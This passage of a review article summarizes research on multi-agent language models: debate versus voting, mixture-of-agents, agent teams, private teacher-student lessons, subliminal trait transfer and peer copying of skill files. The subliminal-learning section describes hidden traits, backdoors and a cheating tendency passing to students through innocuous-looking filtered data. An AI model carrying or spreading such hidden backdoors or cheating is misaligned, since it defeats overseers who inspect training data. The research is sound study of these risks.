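| Debate in which each copy reads only some of the others, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote over the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote did best with both models, although it used only five answers, compared with fifteen for two rounds of debate. Its lead with Qwen came entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K, and on the other five sets, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote was also ahead on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote and the best debate scored nearly the same on both sets tested.

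Later work with more closely matched budgets has mostly found the same. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three small models debating over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but had no advantage over the vote. On a set of common-sense questions, the vote was 2.3 points better. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because each model reread the others' answers in every round. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly better on average under an equal limit on computation, with many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out.

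Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have less to gain from reading drafts because they seldom change their answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B changed its answer 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, compared with 42% to 90% for other models of about that size. In one test, debate scored 90% and a single agent 85%, but debate used 14.6 times as many tokens. A vote might have gained as much, so we can't credit all five points to the exchange. In another test, agents dropped some correct answers during the debate, and the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 75% to 73%.

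### Why debate might not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent assigns a number of units to each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the units. Each time the agent reads another agent's answer, it adds one unit to that answer.

Suppose an agent has seven units for the correct answer and three for a wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own. If four are correct, its chance of being right rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only two are correct, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. When all the agents start at 70%, an average of 3.5 of the five answers are correct, and (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5) is again 70%. In general, if the agent starts with $A$ units and reads $n$ answers, each correct with the same probability $p$ as its own, its expected new probability of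 being right is

$$\frac{Ap + np}{A+n} = p$$

A debate can move an agent towards or away from the truth, but on average the agent's accuracy stays the same. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. The proof assumes that each agent reads others that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

The proof also assumes that each answer counts equally, whatever argument comes with it. If a sound derivation persuades a model more often than a faulty one, debate should raise accuracy, and the theorem can't rule this out in real debates. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, which suggests that good arguments had little extra influence in their tests. On arithmetic, Qwen did worse than the theorem predicts. The vote over its first answers was 99% correct, but the vote after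 five rounds of debate was only 67% correct, below the 81% for a single answer.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones in every case, so good arguments may have some extra influence. But a copy can also improve by moving towards a majority that was already right, and a vote would produce the same answer without any discussion.

Choi and colleagues also tested debate in which agents never abandoned a correct answer, using the answer key to enforce this. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. Without the key, they let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, or had them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. The best of these versions averaged 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

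### When debate does better

Debate helps more when the agents make different mistakes. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and debate then scored 84.2% on medical exam questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. These scores are consistent with a set of 272 questions, which would mean debate got only five more right. On GSM8K, with another set of roles, voting scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams.

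A system could avoid most of the computation that debate requires by having models debate only the questions on which it helps, but these are hard to identify in advance. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tried to identify them from three initial votes. The votes could be used to predict where debate would do no harm, but not where it would help. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains reasoning models for debate.

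### Mixing models or resampling the best one

Many instructions, such as a request for a letter, have no single answer that a program could count. MoA can still combine several drafts, so the fair comparison is with several drafts from one model. Wang and colleagues found that MoA scored 61.3% on AlpacaEval with drafts from six different models and 56.7% with six drafts from one model. But the second figure matches their result when Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote all the drafts. When WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, wrote them all, they reported 63.8%, which is higher than the score with six different models.

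*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same aggregator to combine either six samples from WizardLM or answers from six different models. The WizardLM samples scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six models' answers. The paper calls the method of sampling one model repeatedly Self-MoA.

They then tried three small models that specialized in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, six samples from its specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tested. Much of this advantage came from choosing the right model for each subject. On the mathematics set, the specialist scored 69.6% with a single answer and 69.8% when it combined three of its own answers. With the same proposers for all three subjects, the best mixture averaged 60.0%, and six samples from the best all-round model averaged 59.7%.

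Across more than 70 combinations, Li and colleagues found that the proposers' accuracy and the variety of their answers both improved the final score, but accuracy had the larger effect in all three subjects. Variety is therefore useful mainly when the models are about equally good. For example, after combining 30 samples from one model, they gained about 2% by adding a second model of similar ability and lost more than 1.5% by adding a weaker one.

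### Teams of agents on longer tasks

When agents search the web or edit files, they can also divide the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team designs:

- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a program joins their results without checking them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized:** a coordinator gives work to three agents and combines the results.
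- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, which also exchange messages with one another.

They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Task | One agent | Highest reported team result | Lowest reported team result |
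|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | About 55 (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | About 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | About 56 (independent) |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralized) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

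The results depended on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third examined operations. In Minecraft, an agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and crafts the item, and each step depends on the one before. A team split these steps into separate jobs and spent its effort on messages. Across all benchmarks and designs, using a team changed results by an average of −0.3%. The figures for software repairs and command-line tasks are uncertain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

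Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. Their strictest statistical check supported the claim that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, but not the claim that adding agents helps less on those tasks (p = 0.105). The office tasks are also an exception, since the decentralized teams outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

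The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, not counts of wrong results. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, centralized teams on 53.7%, and single agents on 53.4%, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents. Independent agents exchange no messages, so one agent's error can't mislead another, but it reaches the final result unchecked. A coordinator did catch some mistakes. Agents in centralized teams forgot earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. The hybrid design introduced coordination failures, which occurred in 12.4% of cases.

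Kim and colleagues intended to compare teams and single agents at equal token use, but their figures are inconsistent with this. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew.

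Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in teams doing web research. Centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher.

Kim and colleagues later repeated the web research test with three newer models. The best team design raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The two Gemini models gained far more than the older models had on average, so more capable models do not necessarily benefit less from teamwork. The formula fitted to the older models predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team did better each time.

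## What does a student model pick up from a teacher model?

A teacher model prepares a lesson that a student model uses on later questions, whereas models in a debate exchange drafts of a single answer. The student mostly learns the form of a task from the lesson, and occasionally a private detail from the teacher's data. If the student is then trained on the teacher's output, it can also pick up preferences and skills that nobody would notice by reading that output.

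### Teaching without showing the data

Google's social learning framework is meant for data that people don't want to share. Mohtashami and colleagues give the example of text messages that phone owners have marked as spam or not spam. A new user's phone could learn from these labels. Each teacher reads only its own private examples. The student has no examples and receives only text that the teachers write.

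Teachers can send the student synthetic examples. Each teacher puts some private examples in a prompt, has its model continue the list, and keeps the most probable continuations. An aggregator on the student's side then selects some of these and places them before every question. The main experiments used eight teachers and an aggregator that chose at random.

The teacher can instead write an instruction. Mohtashami and colleagues used a single teacher for this, so the aggregator only had to forward the text. The teacher's prompt contained eight examples and a warning that its description would be the student's only hint.

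The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with Google's PaLM 2-S as both teacher and student.

| Task | No lesson | 8 original examples | 8 synthetic examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 69.8 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 85.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 68.1 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| Spam detection | 14.2 | 96.0 | 86.5 | 92.9 |
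| Spam detection with the two labels listed | 92.7 | 96.8 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| Removing punctuation inserted into a word | 22.0 | 74.5 | 69.2 | 40.4 |

With eight examples per prompt, synthetic examples did significantly worse than the originals in four of the six rows. With 16, they were significantly worse only in the two spam rows. The teachers tended to invent ordinary messages and too little spam. When the question already listed the labels, students did no better with the teachers' examples than with no examples.

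A more elaborate aggregator let the teachers vote on one another's candidates. This often helped when the student received a moderate number of examples, but it made spam detection worse because the teachers also voted for ordinary messages.

### What the student learned from the examples

In many runs, the student scored zero on GSM8K because the teacher's instruction left out the required format, in which the final answer follows four hash signs. The marking program therefore counted every answer as wrong. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the student did little better, at 4.1%. A hand-written note covering only the format brought the student to 16.4%. Examples worked much better, probably because they also showed the student how to reason step by step.

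Some of the synthetic examples contained wrong solutions, which didn't lower the student's score. Mohtashami and colleagues suspect that the student relied on its own mathematical ability and used the examples mainly to learn the format. In another of their experiments, the teacher was a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, which solved only 18.7% of the problems after seeing eight original examples. The larger student solved 63.6% with examples this teacher invented, which supports their explanation because the teacher could hardly have passed on an ability it lacked.

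The scores themselves are history, since even small models now solve most of GSM8K without a lesson.

### Do the lessons leak private data?

Teachers copied a private example word for word in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but a new example can still contain a real name. To look for smaller leaks, Mohtashami and colleagues adapted Secret Sharer, a test that plants an invented secret, called a canary, in the private data:

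1. The program draws up 1,000 sentences that differ only in the secret, such as "The secret code is 1234", and adds one of them to every teacher's data.
2. The teachers produce their lesson as usual.
3. The program measures how probable the student's model finds each of the 1,000 sentences after reading the lesson.
4. The planted sentence's rank is the number of other sentences that the model finds more probable.

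The secret's average rank would be about 500 if the lesson revealed nothing about it, since every rank from 0 to 999 would be equally likely, and 0 if the lesson always revealed it. Over 100 runs each, the average ranks for codes and names on two tasks were between 435 and 467. Mohtashami and colleagues conclude that memorization was either subtle or rare.

The planted secret came first (rank 0) in 3 to 8 of every 100 runs, which suggests that leaks are rare but complete. The paper's table gives one such run as the number to expect by chance, but a probability of 1 in 1,000 over 100 runs gives only 0.1, so the secret came first 30 to 80 times as often as chance would explain. The average rank is a poor measure of the risk to the person whose name leaks, because it would still be about 465 if 7 lessons in 100 gave the secret away and the other 93 revealed nothing.

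The test was also harsh in that all the teachers had the same secret in their data, whereas in the spam example a private detail would usually be on one phone. Mohtashami and colleagues also report that the student became much more confident in the planted secrets when it received the original examples. Synthetic examples therefore reduce leaks, but they come with no formal guarantee.

### Sharing memories that nobody can read

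*Social Hippocampus Memory Learning* (Yi, Zhao and Hu, 2026) describes a more recent method that applies social learning to stored memories. The method is named after the brain region involved in forming long-term memories. Its agents are image classifiers rather than language models, and each has private pictures from a few categories. An agent compresses its internal features for a batch of pictures into one vector and blends this with its earlier memory. A server averages the vectors from many agents and sends the result back, and each agent uses parts of it when classifying new pictures.

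The method's largest improvement in the paper came with 100 agents and a dataset of small images in 200 categories. It reached 46.2% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for the best competing method.

Yi and colleagues present their privacy claim as a theorem, but they argue only that pictures, features and model weights never leave the device. This leaves open what a recipient could infer from the memory vectors, which are compressed averages of internal features. Yi and colleagues warn that sharing such features can expose sensitive information. A canary test would be more informative than their argument.

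Another drawback of the vectors is that people can't read them. Mohtashami and colleagues claim as an advantage of their own framework that people can read and analyze what the teachers send. Language-model agents can keep their memories readable by storing them as text, for example in skill files that their peers may copy.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

However, reading a teacher's output doesn't always show what a student will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student could acquire a teacher's traits from data that had nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with open models:

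1. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model, on 10,000 of these answers. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal with 50 different prompts, 100 times each.

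With Qwen2.5-7B and its default system prompt, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when Nief and colleagues trained and tested the student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an add-on of rank 8 has about 65,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA.

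That conclusion seems too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M when they trained all its weights. But Pythia-160M is more than 40 times smaller than Nief and colleagues' main model, so the result may not hold for larger models.

Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. *Beyond Owls* also reports that backdoors and a tendency to cheat at a game partly transferred.

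### How numbers can carry a preference

The system prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. In small models, much of the signal lies in how often each number occurs, although the *Nature* paper and other studies have looked for it in the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in the biased teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so the order probably matters more there.

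*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes the finding that teachers with different traits would choose different tokens at only a few positions, and that leaving those positions out of training mostly prevents the traits from transferring to the student.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why imitating unrelated outputs can move a student towards its teacher. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta_T$ and that the student still has the original weights. The matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

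$$\delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta \lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models started from different weights, the same change could have quite different effects in each, and the argument fails. The theorem doesn't say how far the student moves or whether it will acquire a particular trait.

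The wolf experiment changed only the teacher's prompt, not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's hidden states. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The vector also helped them predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer.

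A single vector explains only part of what a student picks up. Undoing the student's change along its learned vector removed somewhat more than half of the acquired preference. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the best steering vector they could find raised letter counting to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the student.

### Does the student have to share the teacher's base model?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that teacher and student must start as the same model. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying how the teacher and student were made. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

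| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

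The gains are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. The last column overstates the typical gain because it leaves out students that didn't beat every control. Still, between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, when chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one makes it much larger. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

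Sharing a base model matters less when the teacher passes on its next-token probabilities. The student writes text and learns to match the teacher's distribution at every token. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student. The preference is partly visible in the probabilities, because the teacher gives animal names a higher probability even when the text never mentions them. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between student and teacher, transfer within the same model fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

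### Can people check a lesson by reading it?

Google's student learns in context, so its weights stay the same and the effect ends when the lesson is removed from the prompt. In subliminal learning, training stores the preference in the weights, so the student still shows it when someone asks about animals without the numbers in the prompt. Nief and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which removed most of the preference.

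All of these experiments changed the student's weights, so they don't show that an agent would pick up a preference by reading another agent's numbers in its prompt. Reading a lesson is a reasonable way to check it if it stays in the prompt, although a reader may not know whether a name in an invented message belongs to a real person. The risk changes if a developer later trains a model on the same lessons or the agents' transcripts. The wolf preference got through a filter that allowed only numbers, so a careful reader would have found nothing to remove.

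Someone who trains on another model's output therefore also needs to know which model wrote it and to test the trained student against a control. Such tests can miss a trait because it may show up under one prompt and rarely under another. The student that named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt did so in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits from the LoRA add-on, without access to the training data, but this requires the student's weights.

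## Do agents that can copy their peers outperform agents that learn alone?

In experiments that Jha and colleagues published in September 2026, language models that could copy their peers did not clearly outperform the same models learning alone with the same number of tokens. Agents that work side by side on their own tasks can copy a peer's method or search for a better one, but copying helps only while some of them keep searching. Anthropologists and biologists had studied this problem for decades, and their models of it predict part of what went wrong in the experiments.

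### Rogers's puzzle

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that a group need not benefit when its members can learn from one another. Rogers imagined an animal that chooses between two behaviors, only one of which suits the current environment. In each generation the environment may be disturbed, after which either behavior is equally likely to be right. Individual learners study the environment and always find the right behavior, but doing so lowers their fitness. Copiers adopt the behavior of a random member of the previous generation.

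Suppose the right behavior earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Studying the environment takes away 4 points, copying takes away none, and each generation has a 20% chance of a disturbance. A learner then always scores 10 − 4 = 6. A lone copier among learners gets a behavior that was right one generation ago. There is an 80% chance that nothing has changed and it scores 10; otherwise it scores 0 on average. Its expected score is therefore 8, higher than the 6 scored by the learners it copies.

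As copying spreads, more copiers copy from other copiers, and their information gets older. If a share $p$ of the population copies, Rogers's formula gives each copier

$$10 \times \frac{0.8\,(1-p)}{1-0.8\,p}$$

| Share that copies | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
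| 80% | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| All | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |

If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, and the inherited behavior is right only by chance. Natural selection would not take copying that far, because copying spreads only while copiers earn more than learners. The share of copiers settles at 62.5%, where everyone earns 6, the same as in a population that never copies. The group would earn more with 25% or 50% copiers, but any learner could then gain by switching to copying, so copying would spread until the group's advantage was gone.

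Later theorists looked for conditions under which copying does help the group. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying must make individual learning more accurate or less demanding. "Critical social learning", in which an individual copies first and investigates for itself only if the result is unsatisfactory, outcompetes both pure copying and pure individual learning.

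### Tournaments for copying strategies

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament with a €10,000 first prize to find out which copying strategies work. The 104 entries controlled simulated agents in a multi-armed bandit, a standard decision problem. The agents chose among 100 options, called arms, whose payoffs were initially unknown and could change. In each round, an agent could try a new arm, observe an arm that another agent was using, or use an arm it already knew. Only using a known arm earned a payoff. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

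The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others. When the organizers changed it to learn only on its own, it came last among the ten finalists. Copying worked so well because agents used the best behavior they knew, so a copier saw only behaviors that another agent had already selected. It worked even though 53% of observations in the first stage taught the observer no new behavior.

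But Rogers's problem remained. The better a strategy did in the tournament, the lower its agents' payoffs tended to be when everyone used it. Heavy copiers won by using discoveries made by agents with other strategies. Without those agents, they found new arms only through copying errors, which sometimes gave them a random arm instead of the one they had observed. When the organizers switched these errors off, populations of pure copiers could no longer sustain high payoffs.

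A later tournament, described in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a setting where agents copy and revise skill files. Agents could spend a round improving a behavior they already knew, and any agent that then copied it got the improved version. Across 51 strategies, refinement raised payoffs for the whole population but rarely benefited the agent that did it. The best strategies refined only under restricted conditions. Populations quickly converged on a very small number of highly refined behaviors, and then an agent that copied once and never learned again could displace more sophisticated ones.

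### Counting the cost of what is copied

Jha and colleagues adapted this problem to language models by giving each agent a single token budget for everything it does. In each round, an agent can revise one of its own skills, copy the skill that a peer used in the previous round, or skip learning. It then picks a skill from its library and uses it on a task. An agent that deliberates too long about whom to copy may have too few tokens left to act.

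They compare a population that can copy with one that has the same model and the same number of agents but no access to peers. If $J(C)$ is the average expected reward of the skills in use once a population has spent $C$ tokens in total, the social advantage at matched cost is

$$\Delta J(C) = J_{\text{social}}(C) - J_{\text{solo}}(C)$$

The total includes the tokens used to discover a skill before anyone copied it. Both populations have the same number of agents, so the social population can't outperform the solo one merely by having more agents search in parallel.

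This is a stricter test than reward per token. Jha and colleagues give the example of two students preparing for an exam. One studies alone and would score 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend, scores 80% after five hours and stops. The second student gets 16 points per hour of study, while the first gets only 8.2 after ten hours. But the first student had also reached 80% after five hours, so the friend saved the second student time without making the study more effective. A population can likewise raise its reward per token just by stopping early. Jha and colleagues call this efficient social learning and reserve "effective" for a population that outperforms solo learners with the same resources.

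They call the full ambition recursive social improvement. It requires both a positive social advantage at matched cost and agents that build on one another's work. For example, one agent revises a skill, another copies it, and then that agent or another revises it again.

### Ten agents and 25 arms

In the first experiment, ten agents ran the same model, without skill files, and played 100 rounds of a 25-armed bandit in which each arm's average payoff stayed fixed. In each round, an agent could look up one peer's last arm and payoff before pulling an arm of its own. It had 4,096 tokens per round and earned nothing if it ran out before pulling. Jha and colleagues repeated this with eight sets of payoffs.

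The researchers first used a simple algorithm, instead of a language model, to check that copying helps in this game. Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, an agent adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has tried less often. Social agents also use this rule to decide whether to consult a peer and which one. Over 100 rounds, each social agent earned 25.7 more than a solo agent, mainly because it found good arms sooner. The advantage also held when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but it weakened when they changed every 10.

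The language models did not show the same benefit. The table gives the difference between agents that could observe peers and those that could not, with standard errors where Jha and colleagues report them.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6 ± 13.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8 ± 11.6% |
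| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9 ± 7.8% |

Solo agents earned a reward of roughly 1.9 per round with Qwen, 1.3 with Ministral and 3.0 with GPT-OSS. With all three models, agents earned 30% to 52% less reward per token when they could observe peers, but only GPT-OSS's loss is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying made GPT-OSS less efficient, but weaker evidence about the other two models.

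GPT-OSS failed even though its agents usually copied good arms. When an agent pulled a copied arm and had already found others on its own, the copied arm was better than all of them 93.2% of the time. But the population soon settled on the good arms it could already see and stopped trying the rest, so it used far fewer different arms than the solo population did. Copying helped the agent that did it but made it less likely that anyone would find a better arm, much as in Rogers's model.

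Qwen's agents completed a pull in only 81.0% of rounds when they could observe peers, compared with 98.1% when they could not, because they used up their tokens reasoning about whether and whom to observe. Their total reward hardly changed, so the average reward per completed pull must have been about a fifth higher. This suggests that observing peers improved Qwen's choices, and that the missed pulls cancelled out the benefit.

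### Two fixes that did not close the gap

Jha and colleagues designed a remedy for each problem and applied it to both social and solo agents. The first reserved half of each round's tokens for pulling an arm, which raised the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents completed a pull by 19.5 percentage points. The second blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen, which increased the variety of arms that GPT-OSS's social agents used.

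Both remedies worked as intended, but neither made social agents reliably better than solo agents given the same treatment. With half of the tokens reserved, Qwen and Ministral gained slightly from observing peers, while GPT-OSS still did worse. Forced search raised rewards per round by 1.03 for Ministral's solo agents but only 0.33 for its social agents. It also increased the share of pulls they missed, by 3.6 percentage points for the solo agents and 12.1 for the social agents.

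Jha and colleagues conclude that the models also lack the ability to weigh what they see peers doing against what they have found themselves. That is plausible, but they applied the remedies one at a time, and a model that both searches too little and runs out of tokens might need both remedies at once.

A narrower search does not always reduce short-run rewards. In a variant with a practically unlimited number of arms, all three models discovered fewer arms for themselves when they could observe peers. GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 more per round (standard error 0.47) when the payoffs stayed fixed, but this advantage nearly disappeared when they changed every 25 rounds.

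### Agents that rewrite their skill files

A bandit's arms can't be improved, so copying another agent's choice of arm can only spread what some agent has already found. In the second experiment, populations of five agents wrote, revised and copied skill files for IFBench, a benchmark in which every answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. The models were GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

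After a starting round, the agents learned for 49 rounds. An agent that chose to revise a skill used a program called OpenEvolve, which proposed a new version and scored it on 100 training examples. An agent that chose to observe received the skill file a peer had last used and the file's training score. Jha and colleagues then tested the skills on 200 other examples and counted an answer as correct only if it met every constraint. They ran six populations of each kind for each model.

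In an earlier check with single agents, revising skills raised GPT-OSS's accuracy on this benchmark from 62.6% to 68.4% and GLM's from 54.0% to 60.2%. The table shows the effect of access to peers, measured as the difference between social and solo populations, with standard errors.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at matched cost (points) | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
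| Average accuracy during learning (points) | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Final accuracy (points) | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Tokens spent on learning (millions) | −17.3 ± 2.1 | −1.7 ± 3.3 |

At matched cost, neither difference is statistically significant, so neither model meets the criterion for recursive social improvement. With six populations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +1.0 points for GPT-OSS and from −1.2 to +3.2 for GLM. The data rule out a large benefit for GPT-OSS, but GLM could still have gained half as much from its peers as a single agent gained from revising its skills.

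GLM's social populations were more accurate than its solo populations during learning, but the solo populations had nearly caught up by the end. Jha and colleagues interpret this as faster learning, but part of the lead existed before any agent had copied another. When the researchers subtracted each population's starting accuracy, the lead shrank to 1.03 points. Its standard error is 0.75 points after accounting for the limited number of test questions, so chance could explain the remaining lead.

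GPT-OSS agents observed their peers in 35.9% of rounds, compared with 8.4% for GLM, and made fewer revisions of their own. They spent a third fewer tokens on learning than agents that learned alone and ended up about as accurate. Some of this saving comes from the experiment's design, because every new revision has to be run on 100 training examples, whereas a copied skill already has a score.

### When copying is worthwhile

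GLM's agents did most of their copying early, which suggested that a few early observations might explain its faster progress. To test this, Jha and colleagues made every agent observe exactly four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. The agents still chose whom to observe and which skill to use.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, GLM populations that spread out their observations finished 2.4 points above those that copied early, with a standard error of 0.5. GPT-OSS showed a difference in the same direction, but too small to distinguish from chance. Spreading out observations probably helped because peers need time to produce something worth copying. Of the skills that GLM's agents copied, 79% differed from the file every agent started with when observation was early, compared with 96% when it was spread out.

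GLM's agents with spread-out observations also finished 3.0 points above solo learners, with a standard error of 1.1. This is the largest advantage over solo learning that the paper reports for agents that chose their own peers, and it suggests that a better schedule could make copying worthwhile. However, the comparison uses final accuracy instead of accuracy at equal cost, and the result comes from one of two models. The experimenters also imposed the schedule, so the result doesn't show that the model can find a good one itself.

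### Fewer independent discoveries

Agents built on one another's work. By the last round, 83.3% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS's social populations had been revised, copied, and then revised again. The standard error of 16.7 points implies that this was true of every skill in five of the six populations and of none in the sixth. For GLM, the share was 56.7%.

Jha and colleagues also traced each skill back to the first revision of the starting file it descended from, and counted skills with the same origin as one lineage. With GPT-OSS, the five agents in a social population ended up with skills from an average of one lineage, compared with 4.83 for five solo agents. With GLM, the averages were 2.33 for social populations and 5 for solo agents.

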